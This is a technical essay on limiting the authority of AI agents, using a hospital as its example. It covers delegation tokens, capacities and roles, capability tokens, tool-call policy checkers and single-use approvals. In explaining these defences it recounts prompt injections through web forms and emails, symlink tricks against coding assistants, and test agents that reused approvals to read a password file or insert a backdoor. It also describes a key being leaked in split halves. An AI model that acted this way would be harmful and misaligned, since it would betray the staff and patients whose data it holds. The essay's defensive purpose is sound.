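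A program can also easily request more permissions than it needs, because a single request for several scopes at several systems covers every scope at every system. For example, if an agent needs to read payroll and write to staff records, but requests "read" and "write" for both, it has asked for four permissions, including permission to write to payroll, which it doesn't need.

None of the fields that RFC 8693 defines records the capacity in which the nurse asked. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal to the body that maintains OAuth, also finds that existing standards lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors. The draft would give the program's registration, the authorising principal and the actor separate places in the token, and classify each actor by type. A system could then distinguish an AI agent from a human assistant, but no one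 is required to follow a proposal at this stage.

South and colleagues add a delegation token, signed by the user, that links the user's ordinary login token to an identity token for the agent. The identity token can describe the agent's capabilities and limitations. The delegation token states when it expires or where to check whether the user has revoked it, and can include a summary of the agent's goal. A service that receives it can check that this particular person knowingly authorised this particular agent, whereas in RFC 8693 the service has to trust the authorization server for that.

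The design makes limits on scope optional, which is a weakness if every act should be bounded. South and colleagues argue that any limits should be written as structured rules about resources, because phrases such as "sensitive data" are too vague to enforce. A language model could draft the rules from plain-English instructions for the user to review, though South and colleagues concede that users may miss errors in the translation. They also warn that repeated sign-ins would slow people down, and that the company providing the logins could track what each agent does across services. They assume that the delegator is human, so a hospital would have to extend the framework before its payroll office could delegate any authority.

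### The private user and the office

Lampson and colleagues define a relation called "speaks for". A speaks for B if, whenever A makes a request, the system may treat B as having made the same request. They use this relation, among other things, to represent a job position that different people hold at different times. A hospital's payroll office, for example, acts through clerks who speak for it. When a clerk resigns, the hospital withdraws that clerk's right to speak for the office and leaves the office's own permissions unchanged.

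As defined, the "speaks for" relation is very strong. If the clerk speaks for the payroll office, everything the clerk says counts as coming from the office, so a clerk who wanted a former spouse's address could ask for it with the full authority of payroll. The "as" relation addresses this by naming the capacity in which somebody speaks. The hospital can decide that the clerk *as payroll officer* speaks for the payroll office, and that the clerk as a private user speaks only for the clerk.

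Lampson and colleagues treat a role as a way for people to limit their own authority, for instance while running an untrusted game, so they let a request made in no particular role count in every role. They accept that people must then be careful about what they say outside any role. This does not suit a hospital, because staff who message an agent between meetings will not be that careful. It is safer to treat "private user" as a capacity like any other and to assume it unless someone has stated a different one. A private user's authority covers that person's own leave, mailbox and payslips.

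The authority of an office covers only its official business, and the law has long had to decide how far that extends. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act in that way. This includes steps necessary or incidental to the job. In Open Casebook's example, a principal asks someone to repair a set of brakes. The request might cover choosing a socket or ordering parts, but it plainly doesn't cover opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Similarly, an instruction to pay October's wages covers reading October's hours, but not redesigning the pension scheme.

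*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that authority can follow from a person's position, even if nobody has stated it. It also describes ostensible authority, where a principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably rely on authority that the principal may never have granted. Ostensible authority can settle who is bound by a deal after the fact, but an enforcement point should ignore it, because an email signed "Payroll" can look authoritative without proving that the sender has any authority.

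These doctrines can only serve as patterns, because software is not an agent in the legal sense. Kleinberger (2011), a law textbook, states this, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a legal agent agrees to the principal's control, which software does not do. The test of actual authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believes, so if the hospital applied it directly to a language model, the model would be setting its own limits. The grant therefore has to include incidental steps, or someone has to approve them.

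British public law has a case similar to the payroll clerk's. In Carltona (1943), a company objected that an official had ordered the requisition of its factory, when the regulations gave that power to the Commissioners of Works. Kerr (2020), in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)*, quotes Lord Greene's answer that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". Officials exercise the power under the minister's authority, and the minister remains responsible. This is close to "speaks for", since the official's decision counts as the minister's and a successor can make the next one.

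The principle has limits. *Adams* concerned a 1973 order to detain the Irish republican Gerry Adams without trial. A junior minister had signed the order, but the legislation required that the suspicion justifying detention "appears to the Secretary of State". The UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State had to consider the case personally. In reaching that conclusion, Lord Kerr considered the framework of the legislation, its wording and the gravity of the consequences. The government thinks the court was wrong, and *Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (Benn, 2025) announced clauses that would treat such orders as having always been the Secretary of State's own.

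Lawyers have disagreed for decades about which powers a junior minister may exercise, so nobody should assume that software may exercise them. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture by a justice of the same court, Sales (2025) warns that Carltona may not extend to automated systems, and that a statutory power to delegate to a human being may not permit delegation to a machine. Sales sees less difficulty where AI only helps a person who actively decides. The warning concerns public bodies using legal powers, so it has little bearing on a leave balance. But a public hospital that holds such powers should keep decisions made under them outside the agent's ceiling until it has established that it may automate them, even if the responsible office is willing to lend its authority.

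### The role that ends with the shift

A pharmacist may open any current patient's prescriptions, but only while on call. The authority of an agent acting for the pharmacist therefore has to end with the shift, even though the pharmacist is still employed, logged in and perhaps using the agent.

Short-lived credentials mostly solve this problem. Lampson and colleagues gave delegations a life of about 30 minutes and required the borrower to keep renewing them. But if the shift ends at 20:00 and the agent last renewed its credential at 19:50, the credential works until 20:20. The server should therefore set the expiry to the end of the shift when that comes first.

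An office and a role differ in how the agent should treat unfinished work. A payroll run that a clerk starts at 16:55 can continue after the clerk goes home, because the office is still the initiator. If the pharmacist starts a long search of prescriptions at 19:55, the agent should stop at 20:00, when the pharmacist's on-call shift ends, and offer the task to the next person on call, who may decline it.

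### When the initiator is unclear

When the agent starts the monthly payroll run overnight with nobody logged in, the initiator is the payroll office. The agent is following a standing instruction from someone who was entitled to speak for the office, and that instruction remains valid even if the person has since left. But a nurse's personal request for a weekly rota summary depends on the nurse, so it should lapse when the nurse leaves.

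The credential is harder to arrange. RFC 8693 lets the server issue a refresh token, which a program can trade for new tokens when the user is absent. A refresh token kept for months is in effect a standing permission. Lampson and colleagues suggested a service that would renew the credentials of long-running jobs after the user logged out, but they admitted that they had not worked out the details. If one such service held renewable credentials for everyone in the hospital, a thief who took it over would gain about as much access as by stealing the login that opens all four systems.

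The hospital could store the instruction instead of the credential. Before each run, the authorization server would check that the instruction is still in force and that the office still has the authority, then issue a grant for that night only. The server would still be an attractive target for attackers, but it can be a small program with fixed rules, and it has to be trustworthy anyway because it issues all the other grants.

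A person who can act in two capacities poses a problem even when instructing the agent directly. A payroll clerk, who is also on the payroll, may write, "Change my bank account to this one." The clerk may request the change as an employee and make it as a payroll officer. If the agent merges the two capacities, or tries each until one works, the clerk can approve their own request. The clerk should choose a capacity first, perhaps by opening the payroll office's workspace, and the agent should stay in it until the clerk changes it. South and colleagues propose a similar separation, giving an assistant different credentials for work and personal contexts so that a service can refuse to let it use work documents to fill in a personal form.

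In a shared channel, people who did not ask the agent for anything will also read its answer. Kolhe, who works on AI agent products at the identity company Okta, takes an example from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel, where it runs on the officer's credentials. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent checks that the officer may open the files, opens them, and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to the whole channel.

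Kolhe would have the software check the permissions of everyone in the channel before it retrieves anything, and fetch only what all of them may see. This is another intersection, this time of the readers' permissions. Here, checking the initiator would have been enough, because the analyst asked and may not see executive pay. The readers' permissions matter when the officer asks the same question in the same channel, because the officer may see the answer but the other members may not.

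Limiting the agent to the rights that everyone in a channel shares can make it less useful. If the hospital's ward channel has 40 members and one is a contractor who may see only the rota, the agent can discuss only the rota there. It would often do better to reply privately to the person who asked. Checking rights at the time of posting also doesn't stop someone who joins the channel next month from scrolling up and reading the answer.

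Attackers prefer to use text that the agent mistakes for a request. Kolhe reports that in 2025 the company Noma Security found such a weakness in Agentforce, an agent product from the customer-management software company Salesforce. An attacker could hide instructions in a public web form. When an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent followed the attacker's instructions as well as the employee's. The attacker could then extract customer data through an expired web domain that Salesforce still trusted and that cost $5 to buy.

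Lampson and colleagues also have a notation for this. "A quoting B" makes a statement when A reports that B made it, though B may not have, since "A could be mistaken or lying". Everything the agent reads in a form, an email or a patient's letter is quotation in this sense. If an outsider emails to ask for the staff list, that does not make the payroll office the initiator, and the outsider has no authority to give the agent.

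The rule limits the damage such text can do but doesn't prevent all of it. If a clerk asks the agent to deal with the morning's mail, the grant probably covers reading the inbox and sending replies. Hidden instructions could still lead the agent to send one person's letter to another, and the enforcement point would allow it because the act fits the clerk's authority, the ceiling and the grant. Catching it would require checking the recipient and the content.

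### Why authority must not be pooled

An agent that works for several people at once could treat their permissions as a common stock. To see what this would add, let I₁ and I₂ be the authority of two initiators, G₁ and G₂ their task grants, and C the agent's ceiling. Kept apart, the two tasks allow the acts in I₁ ∩ C ∩ G₁ and those in I₂ ∩ C ∩ G₂. Pooled, they allow

(I₁ ∪ I₂) ∩ C ∩ (G₁ ∪ G₂),

where ∪ means "everything in either set". This contains both of the original sets, plus I₁ ∩ C ∩ G₂ and I₂ ∩ C ∩ G₁. These cross terms can include acts that one person is allowed to do and only the other has asked for.

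Suppose a nurse asks an agent for a colleague's address, under a grant carelessly written to cover it, while a personnel manager asks for a list of training dates. The nurse isn't allowed to see the address, and the manager is but hasn't asked for it. The agent cannot fetch the address for either of them if it keeps the tasks separate, but it can if it pools their authority, even though nobody entitled to the address has requested it.

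Joint authority is legitimate when people combine it on purpose. In Lampson and colleagues' theory, "A and B" make a request together only if each makes that same request. Two managers who both approve one payment meet this condition, but the nurse and the personnel manager do not. A file's owner can also grant access to a combination such as "the accounting program acting for this user", which may then open a file that the user could not open alone. The program must explicitly accept the delegation, because using it adds the program's own authority to the user's, and the program "should not do this accidentally".

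The stricter intersection rule forbids such combinations, which is sometimes inconvenient. For example, the hospital may want nurses to book meeting rooms through the agent without giving them direct access to the booking system. It can do this by recording the right to book as the nurse's own, but usable only through the agent. Anyone who reviews what nurses may do will then see this right, which would otherwise be listed only among the agent's permissions.

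An agent that shares memory between initiators can expose data even when their permissions are separate. If the agent reads a patient's prescriptions for the pharmacist and a porter later asks what is wrong with that patient, the agent may be able to answer from memory. Access checks would not stop it, because it would not need to open a record. Chen and colleagues list the exposure of stored data to other users among the effects of extending a single-user assistant to several people. The hospital can start each initiator's task with an empty memory and load only what that initiator is allowed to see, though the agent will sometimes have to look up the same information twice.

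## The target and the exact action

An instruction hidden in the morning's mail could lead the hospital's agent to send one employee's letter to another. Preventing this requires the checks on the target and the exact action, because a check on the initiator cannot stop it.

A model outputs only words, such as "Sam Patel", "the payroll database" or "config.txt", and other software matches each name to a mailbox, a system or a file. Both checks have to account for this, because a check of the name alone may approve one thing while the agent affects another.

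### From a name to the real object

In July 2026, researchers disclosed an attack that worked on six coding assistants. The attacker planted a symbolic link, a shortcut that the operating system follows to another file, in a software project. The approval dialog showed only the link's name, so the user approved what looked like a change to a project file, and the assistant changed a file in the user's home directory. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) finds that many attacks on coding agents have the same cause, which is that a check approves a name and a later step maps that name to a different object.

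Commey's remedy is ZTAC (Zero-Trust Agent Cells). The agent runs in a sandbox, an area isolated by the operating system, and can reach files, programs and the network only by sending requests to a separate program, the broker. Suppose the agent asks to read config.txt, which is a link to .env, a file where developers often keep passwords. The broker follows the link before applying its rules, which require a person to approve reading .env. The reviewer sees "read .env" instead of "read config.txt". The broker also records the file's inode number, which identifies the file regardless of its name.

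A program could swap a folder for a link after the broker has resolved the name and made its decision, so the broker never opens the file by its path. It starts from the project folder and goes down one level at a time, refusing any link, then compares the file's inode number with the recorded one. If they differ, the read fails. ZTAC also stops the programs it runs from starting further processes, so nothing is left running that could make the swap. Commey tried the swap ten times with each combination of these two defences. It worked every time with both removed and never when at least one remained.

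Commey then ran 74 scripted attacks, including replays of ten disclosed incidents, against ZTAC and some simpler setups. The sandbox in the third row of the table imitates the kind that commercial coding agents use.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded (of 74) | Attacks held for review | Ordinary operations completed (of 46) | Longer jobs completed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
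| List of allowed tools | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowed tools plus a sandbox for commands | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

ZTAC blocks some useful work, requires eight approval prompts across the 46 operations, and adds about four milliseconds to each request. The attack figures come from one small Python project, and the same person wrote the defence and the attacks, so the rate of two in 74 may well differ elsewhere. Perhaps more telling, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC along the way, and seven were mismatches between a name and the object it referred to. For example, a rule protecting the folder .vscode did not match a new folder called .VSCODE, which a Mac normally treats as the same one. A hospital that writes its own software for resolving names would probably make similar mistakes.

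Staff records, unlike files, have no inode numbers, and what a request touches depends on how the application handles it. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each application describes its resources as a tree. A calendar, for example, might divide into years, months and days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, such as "October 2026, read". The application also supplies a function that takes a call with its actual arguments and returns the permissions the call requires. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent holds from those the call requires, and allows the call only if none are left.

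For the nurse's question about leave, the tree might run from staff records to employee 2291 to leave balance. A grant to read only the leave balance covers this lookup but not the employee's home address, even if both requests go through the same tool.

AC4A cannot verify that an application's function correctly identifies the data and action a call involves. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a call that reads a calendar from 1 January to 15 February. The function may list all 46 days, or it may round up to two whole months, which is safe but blocks an agent that holds permission for only those days. If it returns January alone, an agent with permission for January can also read 1 to 15 February. Such errors arise easily, even in their own sample function, which infers the action from words in the operation's name, such as "create" or "edit", and treats everything else as reading.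 An operation called "delete_event" would therefore count as a read. On web pages, AC4A hides elements the agent lacks permission to see, but leaves visible any element that no rule matches. A newly added panel of confidential data would stay visible until someone wrote a rule for it.

### Test systems, live systems and recipients

A target includes the system as well as the record. The payroll office may test changes on a copy of the live system that uses the same employee numbers and commands. "Set the salary of employee 2291" is harmless on the test copy but serious on the live system. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live data was meant to be working in a test environment. Separate credentials are the simplest protection, because if the live system rejects the test credential, a command sent there by mistake has no effect. But if the test copy contains real email addresses, a trial run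 that sends payslips will still send them to real people.

The recipient of a message is also a target, and the software has to resolve it like any other. Suppose a grant allows the agent to write to the contact at a partner organisation. As Zhou and Zhang explain, a trusted directory can establish that the contact is Alice, but an instruction in a retrieved document to copy in Bob only proposes a new recipient, and the document has no authority to add him. A mailing list such as "Ward 7 staff" may have 40 members when somebody approves a message and 41 when the agent sends it, so the enforcement point should expand the list before the decision and compare the membership again at sending.

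ZTAC treats web servers similarly. It permits a particular port on a particular host, and when a server redirects a request, the broker applies the policy again to the new destination. But ZTAC identifies hosts only by name, so if a permitted server's name came to point to a machine inside the organisation's network, the broker would connect to that machine.

### Tokens that name what they open

After the Tymshare incident, Hardy proposed capabilities as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies a thing and permits its use, so it would remove the gap between name and object. If the hospital's agent holds a capability for the leave balance of employee 2291, it presents the token and gets that balance. It supplies no separate name that an attacker could alter, and the token cannot open the record of employee 2292. The open reference that ZTAC's broker keeps to the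 project folder works in much the same way, since the operating system has already tied it to one real folder.

Someone still has to match the name to a record when issuing the token. If "Sam Patel" matches two employees and the software picks the wrong one, the agent will hold a secure capability for the wrong record. Most hospital systems also use a login and a record number, so a gateway would have to accept the capability and translate it. A capability for a mailbox permits writing to that mailbox but doesn't necessarily limit what the message contains, so the check on the exact action has to enforce that limit.

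### Why "may send mail" is too broad

A permission to send mail covers every message to every address. The payroll office usually wants something much smaller, such as one tax form sent to one employee. A rule for that job, and one for refunding a patient who has overpaid, might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Sending a tax form | Refunding an overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Send an email | Pay out a refund |
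| Recipient | The address on file for employee 2291 | The account that paid invoice 8803 |
| Content | The form the office prepared, with no other attachment | A reference to invoice 8803 |
| Amount | One message | At most €120, once |

OAuth originally described permissions with short labels called scopes, such as "read". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023, RFC 9396) extended it so that a program can describe the operation in detail. Its main example is a request to pay €123.50 to Merchant A, with the merchant's account number and a payment reference. The user consents to those details, the authorization server attaches them to the token, and the payment system enforces them. A "locations" entry specifies the server the permission is for, which could keep a permission for the test payroll system from working on the live one.

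Every action listed in a single access description applies to every type of data listed there, just as every requested scope applies to every target system in a token exchange. A program that needs to read contacts and write photos should therefore send two separate descriptions, so that it cannot also write to the contacts.

Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the meaning of most fields to each application, so there is no standard way to tell whether one request covers more access than another. For example, "write" includes "read" in some applications but not in others. Developers also have to learn each application's fields from its documentation or by private agreement. Zehavi's June 2026 draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes a way for programs to look up those descriptions automatically. The standard also leaves it to the payment system to prevent duplicate payments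 while a token is valid, which is an hour in its example of a €123.50 payment.

### Rules on tool calls

An organisation can also check the details of a request before it is sent to the target system. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. A rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages only to "alice". The program blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

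Writing such rules by hand for every request would take too long, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's task and revise them as the agent learns more. In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes rules for those tools. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model limits the recipient to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent then posts the summary.

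The model that drafts the rules reads the same emails, so an attacker might fool it too. Progent therefore passes each revision to a solver, a program that checks by logic whether the new rules allow any call the old ones did not. Revisions that only narrow the rules take effect at once, and those that allow new calls need approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work, with hostile instructions hidden in the data that the tools return. GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the rules. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without a defence. On ASB, another set of simulated attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. A simpler defence, also tested on AgentDojo, removed tools that a task did not seem to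 need but did not check the tools' arguments. It let more attacks through and blocked more legitimate work than Progent did, which is good evidence for checking the exact action and not just the choice of tool.

The experiments provide less evidence about the solver. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every expansion, so the low rates came from the rules and the model's skill in drafting them. Freezing the first set of rules for the whole task was enough to lower the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%, and the rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules and every expansion. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool's output may cause an update to loosen them. The solver detects this loosening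 but relies on someone to refuse it.

Most of the remaining successful attacks on ASB used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, another instance of the problem of names and objects. A rule can also leave some parameters unrestricted. The Slack rule in the main example fixes the recipient but allows any text, so it would not stop the agent from sending that recipient a confidential file.

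### Tying an approval to one operation

Some acts need a person's approval, and that approval should be useless for anything else. European payment rules have a similar requirement, called dynamic linking, which ties a customer's authentication to a specific amount and payee. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, adapt the idea to agents. In their design, a separate program called the custodian holds the password or key, and the agent never receives it. If the agent wanted to change the bank account of employee 2291, it would go like this:

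1. The agent proposes the operation: change this employee's account to the one ending in 4417, once, within five minutes. The custodian generates a random number for this approval only.
2. The payroll officer's own device displays the full operation. If the officer agrees, the device signs a short code computed from the operation and the random number. It also releases a key that the custodian needs in order to unlock the stored password.
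3. The custodian crosses the random number off its list and computes the code again from the operation it has received. It continues only if the officer's signature matches.
4. The custodian makes the change and returns only the result to the agent.

In symbols, the device signs

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)),

where o is the description of the operation, r is the random number, ‖ means "joined end to end", and the label marks what the code is for. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. If the agent changes 4417 to 4418 after the officer has signed, H(o) changes, the custodian computes a different β, and the signature no longer matches. If the agent submits the same approval a second time, r is no longer on the list.

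Yu and colleagues prove that this works under standard cryptographic assumptions and three further conditions, which leave much of the work to whoever installs the system. The description must include every detail that affects what the agent is authorised to do, the officer's device must display all of it, and nothing that matters may be introduced between the signature and the act. For example, a description that left out the currency would still meet the mathematical requirements, but it would permit the wrong payment.

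In Yu and colleagues' tests, a full call took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 milliseconds for a call with an ordinary token. This excludes the time a person needs to read and decide, which will usually matter far more. One signature can cover a list of operations, such as all the payments in a monthly run. An approval can also permit unlimited repetition until it expires, which they suggest for low-risk work such as reading an inbox. Neither option helps if the officer signs approvals without reading them.

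An approval that signs only the words of a request can be misused if those words come to refer to something else. In an early version of ZTAC, a reviewer approved reading cert.txt, which was a link to a harmless test certificate. The agent then pointed the link at the password file and used the approval, which still matched. In another test, the reviewer approved saving a corrected typo to the project's history, and the agent added a backdoor to the program before using the approval. ZTAC now ties each approval to the file that the name actually leads to and, for changes to the project's history, to the content waiting to be saved. Each approval works once and expires after ten minutes. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) has a similar safeguard at a later stage, issuing a single-use token after its own checks have allowed an action.

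### How a correct policy becomes a loose credential

An organisation can get every decision right and still lose the limits on the way to the target system. Zhou and Zhang give a condition that rules this out:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of events that those credentials and rules would allow. The function α translates these events into the policy's own terms, for example by identifying a numbered mailbox as Bob's. ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The condition requires the policy to permit every event that the credentials and rules allow.

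In their example, a user permits an agent to send a summary, S, to Alice, and the software records this policy correctly. As a set of permitted effects, it has one member:

⟦P⟧ = {(send, Alice, S)}.

The software then issues a credential that permits sending mail. If the agent can reach 200 documents and an address book with 3,000 entries, the credential allows at least 200 × 3,000 = 600,000 combinations of document and recipient, of which the user approved one. When the agent sends S to Bob, the mail service verifies that the credential is genuine and delivers the message. Every component has worked as designed, but (send, Bob, S) is on the left side of the condition and not on the right. Checking the credential more carefully would not help, because it does not name Alice. Either the mail service must receive the limits on recipient and content, or an enforcement point must apply them before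 the request reaches the mail service.

The same condition helps to locate the other failures. AC4A's function that returns only January when a call also reads February is a mistake in α, as is a check that accepts config.txt without verifying which file it refers to. But a credential that permits nothing also satisfies the condition, so satisfying it doesn't show that the agent can do its job. It also doesn't show that the policy is right. If the user should have named Bob but approved Alice by mistake, the credentials can match the policy exactly and the summary will still go to the wrong person.

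According to Zhou and Zhang, software can check the condition if the policy and the tools' effects are simple enough to describe in a restricted logical language, α never omits anything a call touches, and the agent cannot bypass the checks. Ordinary mail and payments can come close to meeting these requirements, but three kinds of case are harder.

### A refund in three parts

Suppose the hospital lets the agent pay refunds of up to €500 without approval, and a patient is owed €1,200. The agent could pay €400 three times, and a rule that checks each call separately would allow all three because each is below the threshold. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of existing policy software, which checks each request separately and misses the combined effect of a sequence of permitted acts.

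An agent can get around a refund limit without intending to. When Progent blocks a call, its default message includes the words "Please try other tools or arguments". An agent that has just failed to refund €1,200 might naturally try a smaller amount. Progent's conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call, so rules that use them cannot add up earlier refunds.

The limit has to apply to a running total. If T is the threshold, the agent may refund an amount x without approval only if

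x + (refunds already paid) + (refunds still pending) ≤ T.

With a threshold of €500, the first €400 refund goes through. The second would bring the total to €800, so the agent has to ask for approval. The total should include pending refunds. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could check it at the same moment, both find nothing paid, and both pay €400. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in one indivisible step. If a payment times out, the reservation should stay in place until the bank confirms what happened. A fixed reference number lets a bank recognise an ordinary retry, but after a timeout the agent may change the amount or use a different tool, and then the reference numbers will not match.

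The hospital also has to decide which refunds to add together. A total per invoice misses refunds that the agent spreads over several invoices, and a total per patient misses payments for several patients into the same bank account. If the threshold is meant to limit how much money one clerk can have paid out without approval, the software should keep one total for each clerk and another for each receiving account. Some legitimate requests will then need approval, for example when a patient is due two separate refunds in the same week.

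Splitting also works on information, where there is no amount to add up. Both attacks that succeeded against ZTAC sent a secret key to a server the agent was allowed to contact. One disguised the key by encoding it differently, and the other sent it in two halves. ZTAC searches outgoing requests for text that looks like a key, and neither half looked like one. Commey concludes that a reliable defence must either track where sensitive data goes or never give one agent both the data and a way to send it out.

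### Tools that can do anything

A shell runs whatever commands someone types, and a database query tool accepts any query in its language. When an agent uses either one, the exact action is an entire program, and checking its text reveals little about what it will do. Even a command meant only to display information can be dangerous. In one disclosed attack, a coding agent's list of safe commands included "git show", which displays a project's history. The attacker used an option that writes the command's output to a file to overwrite the project's settings, so that the next routine command ran the attacker's program.

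ZTAC refuses 14 such options by name, but Commey does not rely on lists for general programming languages, because "no argument check can make it safe" when the argument can be any program. Instead, ZTAC runs the program in a sandbox built from the same rules that the broker applies to direct requests. The sandbox limits what the program can reach, so nobody has to predict what it will do. A Python script cannot read the password file, however it is written, and it cannot use the network or start other programs.

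This protection causes most of ZTAC's failures on legitimate work. ZTAC could not, for example, start another program or set up a separate Python environment, both of which are routine in software development. Removing the sandbox would be worse, because ZTAC would then have to refuse Python altogether and would complete only 35 of the 46 operations.

The hospital can treat a query tool in the same way. If the payroll office wants figures on overtime, the agent can use a read-only login to query a copy of the data that contains only hours and departments. No query it writes can then expose anyone's home address. Asking a manager to approve the text of each query offers little protection unless the manager can work out what the query does.

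A sandbox limits a program only while the program runs, but the files it writes can remain afterward. In eight of Commey's attacks, the agent left behind a file that another program would use later, such as a task that a code editor runs when someone opens the project. All eight succeeded against the ordinary sandbox because the other program runs outside it. ZTAC blocked three and held five for review by protecting the kinds of file that Commey knew other tools would run. Someone has to keep the list of protected kinds up to date. The list also cannot cover a test or build file that the agent has a legitimate reason to edit, so only a person or program that reviews the change can catch an attack there.

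### Tools that change after approval

Suppose the hospital approves a tool that puts letters into a standard layout. Six months later the tool's supplier starts sending each letter to an outside company for spell-checking. The tool's name and arguments stay the same, so a rule on tool calls will keep allowing it, even though using it now discloses the letter to another organisation.

Zhou and Zhang suggest that every tool should have an effect contract, a description of what it may read, where it may send data and what it may change. An enforcement point could compare the contract with the approved policy before each call. When the contract changes, the hospital would reconsider whether its existing grants still cover the tool. They also describe ETDI, a proposal in which suppliers sign a versioned definition of each tool so that a changed definition cannot pass as the old one. Both measures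 depend on the supplier declaring the change. The hospital cannot tell from a signed definition what the software on the supplier's servers is doing.

Even an update made in good faith can widen an old permission. Sharma and Grossman point out that a calendar application using AC4A could add working hours beneath each day in its tree without breaking existing permissions. They present this as a convenience, and it is one for the developer, but an agent that a user had allowed to read a day's appointments could then read the working hours too, without any new decision by the user. It would be safer to exclude new branches from old permissions until someone decides to include them.

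The hospital has more control over a tool that runs on its own machines. It can keep the approved version, and it can block the tool's network access, so an update that tries to send letters elsewhere will fail. When a tool runs on the supplier's servers, the letter leaves the hospital before the tool processes it. The enforcement point should therefore treat the supplier as a recipient of every letter, and allow the call only if the hospital would be willing to mail the supplier that letter.

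## The sensitivity of the person or matter concerned

Whether the hospital would mail a letter to a supplier depends on what the letter contains and whom it concerns. The hospital could send a letter about parking permits to almost any company, but it could send one about an employee's drug treatment to very few. The checks on the target and the exact action can establish which letter the agent is about to send and where, but not how much harm the letter would do there.

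The same problem arises when the agent only reads. Suppose a ward nurse asks for a patient's diagnosis and date of admission. This is usually routine, but the patient may be a nurse from the same team, a politician whose illness would make the news, or a porter whom the hospital is investigating for stealing drugs. The initiator, the system and the operation are the same each time. The nurse may have a good reason to ask, since all of these people need care. Instead of refusing the request, the sensitivity check can require evidence that the nurse is treating this patient, return the date without the diagnosis, or hold the request until someone approves it.

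A single number stored with each record would be a poor measure of sensitivity, because sensitivity depends on who opens the record and can change even when the record doesn't. A nurse's own medical record is more sensitive when a teammate opens it than when a stranger at another site does, and a patient's record becomes more sensitive if the patient is elected to parliament. A matter such as an investigation can also be sensitive. A list of the records that investigators opened last week would reveal whom they suspect, even if no record on it were sensitive by itself.

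### Where ratings come from

The oldest formal scheme is military. In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force, modelled a computer that holds documents at several levels of secrecy. A level consists of a rank, such as "confidential" or "secret", and a set of categories, such as "payroll" or "health". One level dominates another if its rank is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. The model has two rules about levels:

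- The simple security property: a program may read an item only if the clearance of the user it runs for dominates the item's level.
- The star property: a program may have read access to one item and write access to another at the same time only if the second item's level dominates the first's.

The star property matters most for an agent. If the hospital's agent has a confidential health letter open, it cannot write to a noticeboard with a lower level, even if the letter or an email instructs it to. The rule works even if nobody recognises the instruction as a trick. But levels don't account for relationships, so a nurse with clearance for confidential health records may open every chart at that level, including a neighbour's. The hospital could create a category for each patient, but it would then have to update the nurses' clearances at every admission and handover. The two rules also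 protect only secrecy, so they don't stop the agent from entering the wrong dose.

In European law, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to certain kinds of data: data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify a person; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of health care. The list is a sensible default for staff records, where it separates a sick note from a training certificate. It is much less useful for patient records, because nearly all of them concern health. It also omits other facts that can do great harm, such as a home address, which may be the most dangerous information in the file of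 a nurse hiding from a violent former partner.

Under contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the norms of the setting it came from, and no information is sensitive in itself. Those norms cover whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence. When a patient tells a nurse about a pregnancy, the nurse may tell the midwife but not the patient's employer. If the hospital is also the patient's employer, its central agent can write to both the midwife and the personnel office.

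| Request | Levels | On the GDPR's list? | Fits the setting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse opens the chart of a patient in their care | Permit | Yes | Yes |
| The same nurse opens a teammate's chart out of curiosity | Permit, if the charts share a level | Yes | No |
| The agent mails a nurse's address to a former partner | Block, if the mailbox has a lower level | No | No |

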